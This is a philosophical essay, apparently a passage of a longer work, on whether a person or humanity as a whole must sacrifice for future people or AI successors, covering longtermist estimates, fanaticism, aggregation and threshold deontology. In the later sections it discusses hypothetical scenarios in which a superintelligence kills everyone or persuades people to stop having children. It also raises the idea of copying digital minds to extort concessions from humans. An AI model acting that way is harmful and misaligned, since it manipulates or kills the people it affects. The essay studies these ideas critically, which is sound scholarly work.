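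Impersonal reasons can apparently create duties. The community in Depletion must conserve even at some loss to itself, and a similar thought underlies Shiller's Future Beneficence Principle, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, which applies only when the living would lose comparatively little. Mogensen (2019), however, argues in *Staking our future* that waiting to conceive a happier child might be better without being obligatory. Even if the community does have a duty, it is choosing how well future people live, given that there will be some. Hardly anyone thinks that a couple must have a child because the child would be happy, even if raising it would be easy for them. Depletion therefore doesn't show that anyone can be required to make a sacrifice so that more people exist.

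In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer explains this by distinguishing reasons that require an act from reasons that only permit it. The suffering in a possible life is a requiring reason not to create it, while the happiness in it is only a permitting reason to create it. That happiness can justify having a child despite the suffering that any life contains. On this view, the happiness of possible people could not oblige the technician to die, however many there were.

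The best evidence on the other side comes from smaller sacrifices. If the technician could stop the infertility by giving up a finger, many people would say that she must, even if the infertility would make nobody alive worse off. Someone who agrees but denies that she must give up her life has to accept a limit on what impersonal reasons can require. A similar limit gave bad results when living people were in danger, but each of them could have complained that his life had counted for nothing. People who never exist could not complain of this, so the limit is unfair to no one.

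One can therefore consistently think that the technician must die for a million living strangers but may refuse to die for any number of people who would otherwise never exist. This position seems more plausible, because the strangers could hold her refusal against her and because the total view gives implausible results about the eggs. But it means accepting that the end of humanity might be far worse than a million deaths without her being obliged to die to prevent it.

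Most threats of extinction also threaten everyone alive, so eight billion people have claims of their own. Future people matter more to the argument when the technician's chance of success is tiny. If staying would lower the risk of everyone's death by one in ten billion, she would save 0.8 of a living person on average. Anyone arguing that she had to stay would then need to count future people.

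## What one person owes to lower the risk of human extinction

If the pathogen is about to kill everyone, the technician can't save herself by walking out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a duty is demanding only because of its effects on the person who has it, so we have to ask how much longer she would live if she refused. Suppose she would normally have forty good years left, but the pathogen would kill her and everyone else within a week. By staying, she gives up at most a week. Even if M is 1,000,000, that week counts for about as much as 480 strangers' lives, so she must stay even to save 500 people, far fewer than the eight billion at risk.

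The case for a duty to die is strongest when the catastrophe is imminent, partly because she would soon die in it anyway. If it is due in twenty years, she gives up twenty years by dying now, and if it is due in a hundred, she gives up all forty years she has left, because she would have died of old age first. A catastrophe in a hundred years would also mostly kill people who have yet to be born, and it is less clear what she owes them than what she owes people alive now.

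Most real dangers are neither imminent nor certain. If there were a one-in-ten chance that everyone would die next week, she would still give up thirty-six years on average by sacrificing herself. If the chance were one in a thousand, she would give up almost all forty. So the chance that she would die anyway hardly reduces her sacrifice unless the catastrophe is close to certain.

### What a small change in the risk is worth

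A real person can at most make extinction slightly less likely. If eight billion people are in danger, lowering the risk by one in a billion saves eight lives on average. The technician would have to die to achieve that if M were five, but not if it were ten.

Counting future people makes the average far larger. The best-known figures come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 paper "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority". He assumed the Earth would stay habitable for another billion years and support at least a billion people at any time. That comes to 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. Lowering the risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in 100 million, would therefore save 100 million lives on average.

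| Reduction in the risk | Average lives saved, counting only people alive now | Average lives saved, counting 10¹⁶ future people |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 8,000 | 10 billion |
| One in 100 million | 80 | 100 million |
| One in a billion | 8 | 10 million |
| One in ten billion | 0.8 | 1 million |

Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that estimates like Bostrom's are inflated. One reason to agree is that the calculation assumes humanity will be safe for a billion years once it has escaped the present danger. If humanity instead faced a one-in-ten chance of extinction in every later century, it would last about ten more centuries on average. With a billion people in each, that is ten billion future lives instead of 10¹⁶. Lowering the present risk by one in 100 million would then save about 100 future people on average, not many more than the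 80 living people it would save.

But an average like this depends mostly on the largest future that has any real chance of happening. Even a 1 per cent chance that later centuries will be safe adds 10¹⁴ lives to the average, which makes the same small reduction worth a million lives. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) uses 10¹⁴ as the lowest of its three estimates. Its main estimate, 10²⁴, allows for the settlement of other planets and for conscious AI. The paper defends strong longtermism, the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. Any of these numbers may be badly wrong, but the average is small only for someone who is almost certain that humanity's future will be short.

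### How a large future overwhelms the multiplier

In *Moral demands and the far future*, Mogensen argues that numbers like these change the debate about how much morality can demand. Philosophers usually illustrate the demandingness objection with rich people who could give to the poor. But utilitarians who accept the total view should apparently put the far future ahead of anyone who is badly off today. Under their theory, the rich would then have to make heavy sacrifices but should not spend the money on the poor.

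A multiplier gives the technician little protection. If her death would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe by slightly more than one in 100 million, she could refuse to die only if M were above 100 million. Bostrom also made a larger estimate of future lives, which assumes that humanity spreads to the stars and minds run on computers. He calculated that, even if this estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, reducing the risk by one part in 10²⁰ is worth at least 10²⁰ lives. She could refuse to die for that reduction only if M were above 10²⁰.

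Setting M that high would avoid requiring people to die for changes in risk that nobody could detect, but Mogensen objects that M also limits the risks people must take in ordinary rescues. Someone who can save *n* people for certain may refuse any risk of death greater than *n*/M. Greaves and MacAskill put the risk of dying on a 500-mile drive at one in a million. If M were 100 million, a person could therefore refuse to drive more than five miles to save a stranger's life. If M were 10²⁰, they could refuse to drive more than about seventy yards to save everyone alive.

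This is a good argument against relying on a huge multiplier, but it applies only if the welfare of people who might never exist can require sacrifices in the same way as the welfare of people already alive. If it can't, lowering the risk by one in 100 million counts as saving only 80 people, and an M of 100 is enough to let the technician refuse.

Mogensen also offers a counterexample to Elizabeth Ashford and Peter Railton's claim that utilitarianism would be much less demanding if there were no extreme poverty. In his economic model, everyone within a generation is equally rich, and each generation consumes some of what it produces and invests the rest for later ones. Suppose that investments return 4 per cent in each period, that the chance of extinction in each period is 0.1 per cent, and that a given percentage rise in consumption is equally good for rich and poor. Total welfare is then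 greatest if each generation saves about (4 − 0.1)/4, or 97.5 per cent, of its output. Mogensen admits that the model is a gross simplification, but a more realistic one by the economist James Mirrlees still required saving up to half of net income.

Many economists avoid such results by giving welfare less weight the later it comes. But if the weight falls by 1 per cent a year, sparing one living person a one-in-a-million risk of death matters about as much as preventing four quadrillion deaths 5,000 years from now, which hardly anyone could believe.

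Murphy's fair-share limit, which reduces what a donor owes to the poor, doesn't reduce what a person owes to prevent extinction either. If later generations will also do their part, humanity is likely to last longer, which makes preventing extinction worth more. Each generation can therefore be required to give up more when more people comply.

Mogensen argues that the far future remains important even if we reject the total view, because the procreation asymmetry still leaves strong reasons to prevent miserable lives. Infantile Tay-Sachs disease, which causes great suffering and kills young children, affects about one in 320,000 newborns in the United States. At that rate, it would affect more than 30 billion of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future people, so someone who accepts the asymmetry has an enormous reason to prevent it. But this reason can't support a duty to die to prevent extinction, since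 those children will exist only if humanity survives. The technician's reason to stay would have to come from the people already alive.

### Whether high stakes override ordinary permissions

Greaves and MacAskill don't rely on utilitarianism when they turn from what is best to what people ought to do. Their argument is roughly this:

1. People ought to choose one of the best options when an enormous amount of good is at stake, they would not have to breach a serious constraint such as the one against killing, and they would give up comparatively little.
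2. The most important decisions people face today are like this.
3. So in those decisions, people ought to choose one of the best options, which will also be one of the best for the far future.

They support the first premise with examples of emergencies. They think that in wartime people may no longer be free to buy luxuries, live with their families or even avoid serious risks to their lives. But the premise overrides only minor permissions, and they allow that saving one's own child might always be permissible, however much is at stake. The technician's permission to preserve her own life isn't minor either, so their argument doesn't require her to die, though it could require her to give money or change jobs.

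Charlotte Unruh, in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), rejects the first premise. She thinks people have to help others often enough but are free to choose how, and have no general duty to bring about the best outcome, even when they would lose little by it. The blog post *In defense of stakes sensitivity* replies with a case in which a man could press a button to send a robot lifeguard to a drowning woman, but doesn't because saving her would do nothing for music, the cause he has chosen. If a second button would help the arts and he can use only one, some people may think he can choose the arts over one life. But hardly anyone would think so if the first button prevented a genocide.

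The reply refutes the claim that people may let others die for no reason. It does not show how much anyone must give up, because pressing either button takes no sacrifice. The post also says that "ought" can refer to what a morally ambitious person would choose rather than to duty. Premise 1 is much harder to deny on that reading, but the conclusion is then only a recommendation.

Another objection is that most of the good at stake would go to people whose existence depends on the decision. Greaves and MacAskill reply that this is also true of climate change policy, and that governments clearly ought to act there anyway. But climate policy resembles the choice in Depletion, because it mainly affects how well future people live rather than whether any exist.

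### Fanaticism

Suppose we can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million people on average, a thousand times as many, but it will almost certainly save nobody. Greaves and MacAskill, who give this example, admit that it seems at least permissible to save the thousand. Fanaticism is the view that any certain good is worth giving up for even a tiny chance of a large enough good.

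The most worrying cases involve chances for which there is almost no evidence. A man in the corridor might tell the technician that he is a wizard and will save 10⁴⁰ people in another universe if she seals herself in. She thinks this is nonsense, but if she gives his story even one chance in 10³⁰, her death would save ten billion people on average. A theory that required her to die for this would let anyone oblige her to die by claiming that it would save a large enough number of people.

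The case for fanaticism is that the alternatives are also hard to accept. Greaves and MacAskill report an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas about a sequence of gambles. For example, we might start out certain to save a thousand people. At each step, we cut the chance of success by one per cent of its current value but save ten times as many people if we succeed. Each step looks like an improvement, but after about 2,750 steps the chance of saving anyone is one in a trillion. If each gamble is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, the last is better than the first.

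Anyone who wants to avoid this result without giving up transitivity has to say that at some step a slightly lower chance is not worth taking, however many more people it could save. Beckstead and Thomas show that this leads to extreme caution in some cases, and in others makes an option's value depend on facts the option can't affect. For instance, if there is an upper limit on how good the world can be, the value of saving a thousand people may depend on how many happy people live in a distant galaxy. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper by Greaves and MacAskill, Hayden Wilkinson (2022) also argues that denying fanaticism has implausible consequences.

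A simpler way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore all chances smaller than, say, one in a million. But if a thousand people could each lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion, this rule would allow each of them to ignore the danger, although together they could lower it by one in a million. One in a million is about the risk of dying on a 35-mile cycle ride, which is enough to make wearing a helmet sensible.

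Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion of well-chosen spending could lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in 100,000. A donor who gave $10,000 at that rate would lower it by only one in ten billion. They are less sure how to treat chances that small, so they think their case is stronger for whole societies than for individual donors. But they suspect that our intuitions about such small chances are unreliable.

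The donor's chance still seems different from the wizard's. It is a small share of something that many people could probably achieve together, and further research could confirm or correct the estimate. If a hundred thousand people made the same gift, they would change the risk by one in 100,000, whereas the wizard's story would be no more credible however many people obeyed him. Someone can therefore take the donor's chance seriously and dismiss the wizard's without a general theory of which small chances to ignore.

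Someone who accepts fanaticism can still deny that anyone has to die for the gamble with a quintillion lives, since people aren't always obliged to choose the better option. But a finite multiplier would not justify that denial if enough people were at stake.

### Each person's share of the chance

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, argues that reducing a risk to a huge number of people can save many lives on average even if none of those people has a strong claim to help. In her example, a philanthropist called Arthur can either pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or fund AI security research that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal catastrophe in a country of 100 million people. The research would save 50 people on average, but it would lower each citizen's risk of death by only one in two million, while the treatment would take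 each patient from certain death to almost certain survival. People who doubt that many weak claims can outweigh a few strong ones will think Arthur should help the patients.

This way of judging is called *ex ante* because it is based on each person's prospects before anyone knows what will happen. If the technician lowers everyone's risk by one in a billion, someone with forty years left gains about 1.3 seconds of life on average. Nobody could demand the rest of the technician's life for that. Partial aggregation doesn't change this, since a claim to 1.3 seconds is even weaker than a claim to avoid a headache. Future people add many more claims, but these are tiny as well. Curran grants, for the sake of argument, that future people have ordinary claims to be helped, so she doesn't need to settle the non-identity problem.

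Others judge *ex post*, by the claims of whoever would turn out to be harmed. This can make a great difference when people's risks are independent. If a vaccine spared each of eight billion people a separate one-in-a-billion risk of death, it would save about eight people, and each of them would have a strong claim to it even though nobody could say who they were. Extinction is different because it kills everyone or no one. If the technician lowers that risk by one in a billion, she will almost certainly save nobody. Curran thinks *ex post* claims should also be discounted for their improbability, so in this case they are again extremely weak. She argues in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that contractualism, the kind of theory Scanlon defends, is largely incompatible with longtermism.

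Under these views, the technician does not have to give up her life, but she also has to do almost nothing else. Suppose that pressing a button for one second would lower everyone's risk of extinction by one in a billion, which gives each person 1.3 seconds of expected life. If M is 10 and claims never add up, she owes each person at most about an eighth of a second of her own life for that, so she would not have to press the button.

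Greaves and MacAskill make a similar objection with real examples. A Briton who fought in the Second World War could improve any other person's prospects only slightly, and the same is true of someone who votes or cuts her carbon emissions. They think at least some of these people clearly have a duty to act, but concede that none of them is giving up a chance to save many identifiable people, as Arthur would be if he chose the research. Karri Heikkinen, in a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute, thinks defenders of strong longtermism should attack the views that limit aggregation directly instead of accommodating them.

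People who limit aggregation have another way to explain the soldier's duty, though. Every Briton had a strong claim to be defended, and each could fairly be asked to contribute. The same reasoning could apply to extinction. Suppose Greaves and MacAskill are right that $1 billion could lower the risk by one in 100,000. Shared among eight billion people, that is 12.5 cents each. In return, each person with forty years left would gain up to three and a half hours of life on average. Each person, considered separately, has a good reason to want this. Curran's argument therefore allows for a duty to contribute to a shared effort, but it would be very hard to argue that anyone's fair share was her life.

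### Money and work rather than death

Greaves and MacAskill discuss how people should spend their money and choose careers, but not whether anyone should die. It is hard to think of a realistic case in which someone's death would make extinction less likely. Even a person who cared only about preventing extinction would do better to stay alive. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, she would lower the risk by about two in a billion if she gave $5,000 a year to AI safety for forty years. If she died, she would give up those gifts and any useful work she might have done. Nobody could tell whether so small an effect was even in the right direction. So a real person who concludes that humanity needs her to die is almost certainly wrong about the facts.

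*The moral case for long-term thinking* (MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley, 2021) concludes that people are required to help protect the long-term future because the benefits are large and the personal sacrifices comparatively small. This conclusion is most plausible for money that people have already decided to give away, since they lose little by choosing a different charity. Changing careers can be a real sacrifice, but usually a much smaller one than dying.

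The total she must give is harder to determine. On the lowest of Greaves and MacAskill's three estimates, every $100 spent on AI safety does as much good as saving 100 lives. If losing $100 is as bad for the donor as losing a day of her life, she must give it even if M is 1,000,000. The same is true of the next $100, and she will have little left by the time M no longer requires her to give. Greaves and MacAskill reply that, even if there is a cap on what morality can demand over a lifetime, most people in rich countries are far from reaching it. That is probably true, but without such a cap, or some limit on what possible people's welfare can require, she would have to give until she had very little left if their figures are right.

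If we count only people alive now, $1 billion spent on AI safety would save at most 80,000 of them on average, or one for every $12,500. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that mosquito nets save a life for about $4,000. On these figures, someone who thinks she owes nothing to possible people should buy nets first. But their estimate for AI safety is meant to be cautious, and they admit there is no hard evidence for it. If the spending were ten times as effective as they assume, it would save a living person for $1,250, and she should fund AI safety instead.

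## From one person's sacrifice to humanity's

Even if the technician must die for enough strangers, humanity might not have to give up its future for enough successors. To get from one to the other, someone would have to argue roughly like this:

1. A person must give up her life once enough others would gain from it.
2. Humanity stands to the beings who would replace it as the technician stands to the strangers in the corridor.
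3. Enough such beings would gain if humanity gave way.
4. So humanity must give way.

Premise 2 is the weak one. The technician has a personal permission that we can weigh against the strangers' lives, and it isn't clear that humanity has one. The cases also differ in whose lives would be given up and in whether the beneficiaries already exist. To keep these problems separate, we will assume for now that possible successors count as much as living strangers.

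### Whether a group has a permission of its own

Robert Nozick, whom Sanchez (2006) quotes, argued that no social entity has a good of its own to make sacrifices for: "There are only individual people, different individual people, with their own individual lives." Nozick was objecting to using one person for the benefit of others. But if he is right, humanity has nothing to protect beyond what its members would lose.

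Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, doubts that people who talk about humanity just mean all living humans. They seem to mean something more like a corporate body, perhaps one that outlives its members as a university outlives its staff and students. Even so, it would be odd if such a body had a permission on top of its members' own. Suppose that two technicians have to seal themselves in together and that M, the weight each may give her own life, is 1,000. Together they may refuse to save up to 2,000 strangers. If the pair had a further permission worth another 1,000, they could refuse to save 3,000. By the same reasoning, ten people would be permitted to let more strangers die if they first formed a club.

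Economists sometimes treat a whole generation as a single agent with a limited duty. Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, imagines an investment open only to the first generation. Each unit it gives up brings a small benefit to every later generation, forever. If all generations count equally, any sacrifice is worth making, and a larger one is always better. In a more realistic model, every generation can invest. The best savings rate is then 1/θ, where θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Arrow cites estimates of θ of 1.5 or less, so each generation should save at least two-thirds of its income.

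Arrow called this an "incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". He assumed instead that a generation can recognise a duty to treat all generations equally without sacrificing itself completely to that duty. He seems right about the strain, but it falls on individual people, who would each have to live on a third of their income. Each person's permission to refuse so large a sacrifice is enough to explain why it is too much to demand.

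Reasons that belong to a group are easier to defend. Parents may favour their children over strangers, and their grandchildren somewhat less, but nobody has family ties to most of the people who will be alive in two centuries. Mogensen (2019), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, suggests that everyone now alive may *share* reasons of partiality towards the generations that follow, an idea he calls global collectivism. If so, a group can have reasons that no member has alone. But these are reasons to care more about near descendants than remote ones, and they don't let the living count their own lives for more than M.

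### Adding up eight billion permissions

Suppose that everyone alive would have to die and that each beneficiary would gain a life as good as the one a human lost. If humanity has no permissions beyond those of its individual members, each of the eight billion people may give their own life M times the weight of someone else's, so they must give way only if there are more than 8 billion × M beneficiaries.

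| Beneficiaries | Beneficiaries for each living person, and so the lowest M at which everyone may refuse |
|---|---|
| 10¹² | 125 |
| 10¹⁴ | 12,500 |
| 10¹⁶ | 1.25 million |
| 10²⁴ | 125 trillion |

Bostrom's figure for the people the Earth could still support was 10¹⁶. With that many beneficiaries, humanity may refuse only if M is at least 1.25 million. If M were that high for small losses too, people would be allowed to let a stranger drown to avoid being half an hour late. Humanity's size makes no difference, because eight billion people facing 10¹⁶ beneficiaries are in the same position as one technician facing 1.25 million strangers.

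However, the beneficiaries have to be extra lives, because anyone who counts AI systems that might never exist must also count humans who might never exist. If humanity would otherwise have had 10¹⁶ descendants with equally good lives, replacing them with 10¹⁶ AI systems would gain nothing. Replacing them with 1.1 × 10¹⁶ AI systems would gain 10¹⁵ lives, or 125,000 for each person now alive.

The sum also assumes that everyone refuses together. If some people volunteer, the rest may lose their permission to refuse. Suppose that M is 2 million, so that eight billion people can count their own lives as 1.6 × 10¹⁶ and may refuse to give way to 10¹⁶ successors. Suppose also that the successors will exist only if every human dies. If half of humanity volunteers, the other four billion people can count their own lives as only 8 × 10¹⁵. The volunteers' lives add almost nothing to that, so the people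 who want to refuse must give way as well. If everyone but one person volunteered, she would face 10¹⁶ beneficiaries alone. It is strange that some people's generosity could give others a duty to die. But someone who accepts a threshold for the technician can't call this absurd, because the last person to refuse is in the technician's position.

An official deciding on everyone's behalf has even less to appeal to. As Parfit said in reply to Taurek, David's permission to save himself doesn't extend to an onlooker. If M is 2 million, the official may count herself as 2 million people and everyone else as one each, for a total of about 8.002 billion, far below 10¹⁶. She could perhaps claim to represent the others' interests, as a lawyer represents a client's. But a much simpler reason to refuse is that she has no right to give up other people's lives.

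### Whose lives they are

The technician can decide to die, but she can't make that decision for her neighbour or her neighbour's child. Humanity could sacrifice itself only if some people decided for others. A referendum would not help much, because even if 99 per cent of voters chose to give way, tens of millions would have voted against, and babies could not have voted at all.

In the earlier case, a bystander who pushed the technician into the laboratory seemed to wrong her even if she had a duty to stay. Similarly, even if each of eight billion people ought to give way to AI, it would not follow that anyone may force them to.

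One well-known explanation of why this would be wrong doesn't cover the case. Some deontologists, who think an act can be wrong even when it would have the best results, base morality on a right not to be used. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, this right forbids using people's bodies, labour or talents without their consent for others' benefit. It explains why a surgeon may not cut up a healthy patient to save five others, but it doesn't forbid turning a trolley away from five people and towards one, because the five would be just as safe if the one were not there.

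Forcing people to build AI successors would count as using them in this sense. Killing people to free up land and electricity for the successors would not, because the successors would do just as well if those people had never existed. So the objection has to rest on an ordinary constraint against killing, which many other deontologists accept. The trolley case is not a precedent for breaking that constraint, because the five people on the track are already in danger and successors who don't exist are not.

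Shiller has in mind the sort of ending in which people stop having children, so nobody would have to be killed. He rules out force and suicide, and he allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may leave people free to have human children. But if people are free to have them, humanity would end only if almost everyone agreed not to. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, gives a range of 150 to 40,000 for the smallest population that could sustain itself. Even at the top of that range, one person in 200,000 could keep humanity going, provided that they could find each other. A plan that let people refuse would therefore probably shrink humanity without ending it, and any plan that did end it would almost certainly have involved force.

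### Whether enough lives could justify force

The legal philosopher Michael Moore declared himself a "threshold deontologist" in 1989. According to *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000), he holds that nobody may kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but that doing so becomes permissible, and perhaps mandatory, once enough lives are at risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is equally plausible that personal permissions end at some threshold. On that view, the technician must stay to save a million people.

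These thresholds can differ. Someone might think that the technician must die for 1,001 strangers but that a bystander may push her in only to save 100,000. If killings and rescues both add up, that person also seems committed to accepting that it would be permissible to kill all eight billion humans for the sake of 10¹⁶ beneficiaries. That is 1.25 million beneficiaries for each person killed, well above 100,000.

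The best reply draws on Alexander's description of threshold deontology, in which the threshold matters especially when killing would avert something horrible, as opposed to "merely making people quite well off". A million people in the city will die if nobody seals the door, whereas the possible successors will suffer nothing if humanity stays, because they won't exist. A threshold deontologist can therefore allow the bystander to push the technician and still forbid anyone to remove humanity, however many successors there would be. This reply would not cover AI systems that already existed and would suffer terribly unless humans gave way.

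The kind of threshold also matters. The simplest is a fixed amount of harm, such as 10,000 deaths, beyond which constraints lapse. If only results count after that, someone could kill eight billion people to save eight billion and one. A sliding threshold rises in proportion to the wrong, so if saving 10,000 lives could justify one killing, killing eight billion people would require saving 8 × 10¹³ lives. This is more believable, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it may give the same verdicts as a consequentialism that puts extra weight on harm the agent personally causes.

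Alexander mainly objects that any threshold is arbitrary, but he also argues that people could exploit one. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 and 999 people are in danger. A rescuer could pull one more person into danger and so justify killing an innocent person to save all 1,000. Exploiting a threshold would be far easier with AI. If digital minds could be copied, someone might make a trillion of them and then announce that they would all be deleted unless humans gave up their power stations. A threshold deontologist could refuse to count lives that someone had endangered to reach the threshold. That seems right, but it is an extra rule that doesn't follow from the idea of a threshold.

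In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Moore answers the charge of arbitrariness by arguing that the most stringent obligation wins on both sides of the threshold. The constraint against killing is more stringent than the duty to save two people but less stringent than the duty to save a great many, so no new principle takes over at the threshold. This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds are ad hoc, but it doesn't establish where the threshold is. Someone who could only place it somewhere between 10,000 and ten million lives for each killing wouldn't know whether 1.25 million was enough, and should not kill anyone on a guess.

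Absolutists reject every threshold. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", which is hard to accept when one killing would prevent the destruction of a city. It is much easier to accept here, because humanity would simply go on if nobody did the killing.

### How humanity ends and what is missing afterwards

Even if humanity could end without anyone being wronged, it might still be bad for there to be no humans. Torres separates *Going Extinct*, the process by which humanity ends, from *Being Extinct*, the condition afterwards. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it made people suffer or cut their lives short. On equivalence views, that is all that could be bad about extinction. On further-loss views, humanity's absence would be another loss, and perhaps a much larger one. Pro-extinctionists think its absence would be an improvement.

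Torres applies these views to an artificial superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. In one scenario, it kills everyone within a week. In another, it persuades everyone that having children is wrong, and humanity dies out over 120 years.

| View | It kills everyone | It persuades everyone to have no children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad |
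| Further-loss | Very bad, and the lost future makes it worse | Still very bad |
| Most pro-extinctionists | The killing is very bad, but the world afterwards is better | Good |

Torres, who holds a qualified equivalence view, thinks that the process of going extinct could be worse than any ordinary catastrophe. People who suffer in a disaster usually have the comfort of knowing that others will survive and rebuild, but people living through extinction would not.

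On all three views, killing everyone would be very bad. So someone could believe that a world of flourishing AI systems would be better than one with humans in it and still think that nobody may kill to bring it about. The three views disagree only about replacing humanity without killing anyone. In that case, a defender of replacement can argue that the successors would make up for most of what was lost, because they could have welfare, art and science of their own.

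The definition of "human" can obscure this distinction. Torres points out that Greaves and MacAskill use the word to include non-biological descendants with at least comparable moral status. By that definition, a superintelligence that counted as such a descendant could kill every member of *Homo sapiens* without causing human extinction. Torres compares this to genocide. Calling the successors "human" may be fair if they really did carry on what mattered, but eight billion people would still have been murdered.

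### Who could object

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, approaches extinction as a contractualist, so like Scanlon she asks who could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it. She considers four things that might be wrong with extinction:

1. It would prevent millions of people from being born.
2. It would end rational life and civilisation.
3. It would cause living people pain or death.
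4. It would traumatise people psychologically.

She thinks only the last two give anyone grounds to object. People who are never born can't reject a principle, and civilisation isn't a person. If everyone freely stopped having children and nobody suffered for it, she would not call the result wrong.

Her view doesn't protect humanity from a peaceful and voluntary end. But it doesn't support a *duty* to give way either, because AI systems that are never built can't object any more than children who are never born. On her view, only existing people and any existing AI systems with interests have a say, so the 10¹⁶ beneficiaries in the sum don't count.

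In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) challenge the assumption, shared by Finneron-Burns and Frick, that merely possible people have no claims. If possible people do have claims, humanity's unborn descendants could object to extinction, but unbuilt AI systems could object to humanity's survival. Giving claims to possible people therefore doesn't by itself favour either side, and we would again have to compare the totals.

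In a second paper, *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that even a unanimous decision to go extinct would wrong somebody, because earlier generations gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity and ending humanity would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. This argument has some merit. If a woman died to save her town's children, their throwing their lives away the next day would be a kind of betrayal. But the children and grandchildren of people who made sacrifices long ago have already lived, so those sacrifices have already served most of their purpose. It is also hard to know whether people who died for posterity would have minded if posterity turned out to include AI.

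### Whether it is worse to end sooner

Humanity will presumably die out eventually, whatever anyone does now. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that it doesn't matter exactly when this happens. His comparison with white rhinos, which Frick tried to answer, was meant to show this.

Shiller cites Lenman in support of replacement, since the case against it is weaker if humanity's ending sooner isn't bad in itself. But if humanity's history would not be better for lasting another billion years, it is hard to see why an AI civilisation's would be. The estimate of 10¹⁶ beneficiaries depends on such a long future. A defender of replacement who agreed with Lenman could still argue that the successors would live *better* than the humans they replaced, but could not appeal to how many successors there would be.

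Several philosophers have tried to explain why humanity's early extinction would be worse than a later one. *Unfinished Business* develops Jonathan Bennett's suggestion that going extinct soon would leave important business unfinished. Torres mentions one possible example, a complete scientific theory of the universe. This is a reason to stop an asteroid but a poor reason to refuse replacement by AI, because the AI could finish the theory, perhaps faster than we would.

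Clifton (2025), in *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?*, raises a problem for the utilitarian explanation, on which postponing extinction matters when it adds to total happiness. Losing a utopian future would be terrible and losing a dystopian one would not, yet the dystopia could contain more total happiness if it lasted longer or had more people. If that is right, we can't show that our successors' future is worth having by increasing their number. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues instead against the view, held by Frick among others, that humanity's existence has a value beyond the welfare of future lives. He thinks such views will inevitably run into conflicts involving that additional value. Without it, there is less reason to prefer humanity's survival to successors who really would live better.

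None of these explanations includes what the living would lose by being the last. Scheffler, whose multiplier much of the argument so far relies on, argued in later books that they would lose a great deal. Torres reports that Scheffler thought many people would become despondent and detached from much of what gives their lives value if they knew humanity was about to end. Part of his explanation is that valuing something involves wanting it to last. People who love music or friendship want to enjoy them and also want them to continue to exist.

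If Scheffler is right, even a peaceful extinction in which nobody dies early involves a large sacrifice, and this changes the calculation. Suppose first that people keep their lives but lose a tenth of the good in them, mostly because they can't have the children they wanted. Their combined loss would be equivalent to 800 million lives, so they could refuse to make way for 10¹⁶ successors only if M were at least 12.5 million. If they lost half the good in their lives, M would need to be only 2.5 million, which is still enormous.

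How much they would lose probably depends on what came next. Shiller says the last humans need not be lonely or in despair, since they would have each other and their artificial progeny for company. That might be true of a composer who knew AI systems would go on playing her music, but their company would be less comforting to someone who had spent her life trying to cure a human disease.

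## The argument that humanity should give way to AI

In the sums so far, each successor's life is about as good as a human one. If successors could live much better lives, far fewer would be enough, perhaps only one. In 1974 Robert Nozick used this possibility to argue against utilitarianism. He imagined "utility monsters", which gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Utilitarians seem committed to letting everyone "be sacrificed in the monster's maw", because that would increase total welfare.

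A second dinner normally does someone less good than the first, so a utilitarian has reason to share food. But a utility monster never gets full. If every portion does the monster ten times as much good as it would do a starving villager, the utilitarian has to give the monster all the food and let the village starve.

A monster is also a problem for people who aren't utilitarians. Suppose the only stranger in the technician's corridor is a being that would lose 2,000 times as much by dying as she would. Under pairwise comparison, she could refuse to die for eight billion humans, but if M is 1,000, she must die for this being, because its claim alone is more than M times as large as hers. It is hard to believe that she owes this one being what she doesn't owe everyone else alive. Anyone who agrees has a reason to doubt that the strength of a claim depends only on how much welfare is at stake.

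Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times more worth living than the best human lives, but he pointed out that a large enough population would have the same effect. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that digital minds might surpass us in both quality of life and number. They consider the term "utility monster" potentially offensive, so they use "super-beneficiary" for any being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They distinguish it from a "super-patient", whose interests would count for more because it had a higher moral status than ours.

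### How a digital mind could benefit more than a human

The simplest way to create many digital minds is to copy them. Anyone with enough hardware can copy a program, so a population of digital minds could grow as much in a few years as a human population does in centuries. Each mind might also need very little energy. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. At that rate, the energy that supports eight billion people could support 960 billion digital minds.

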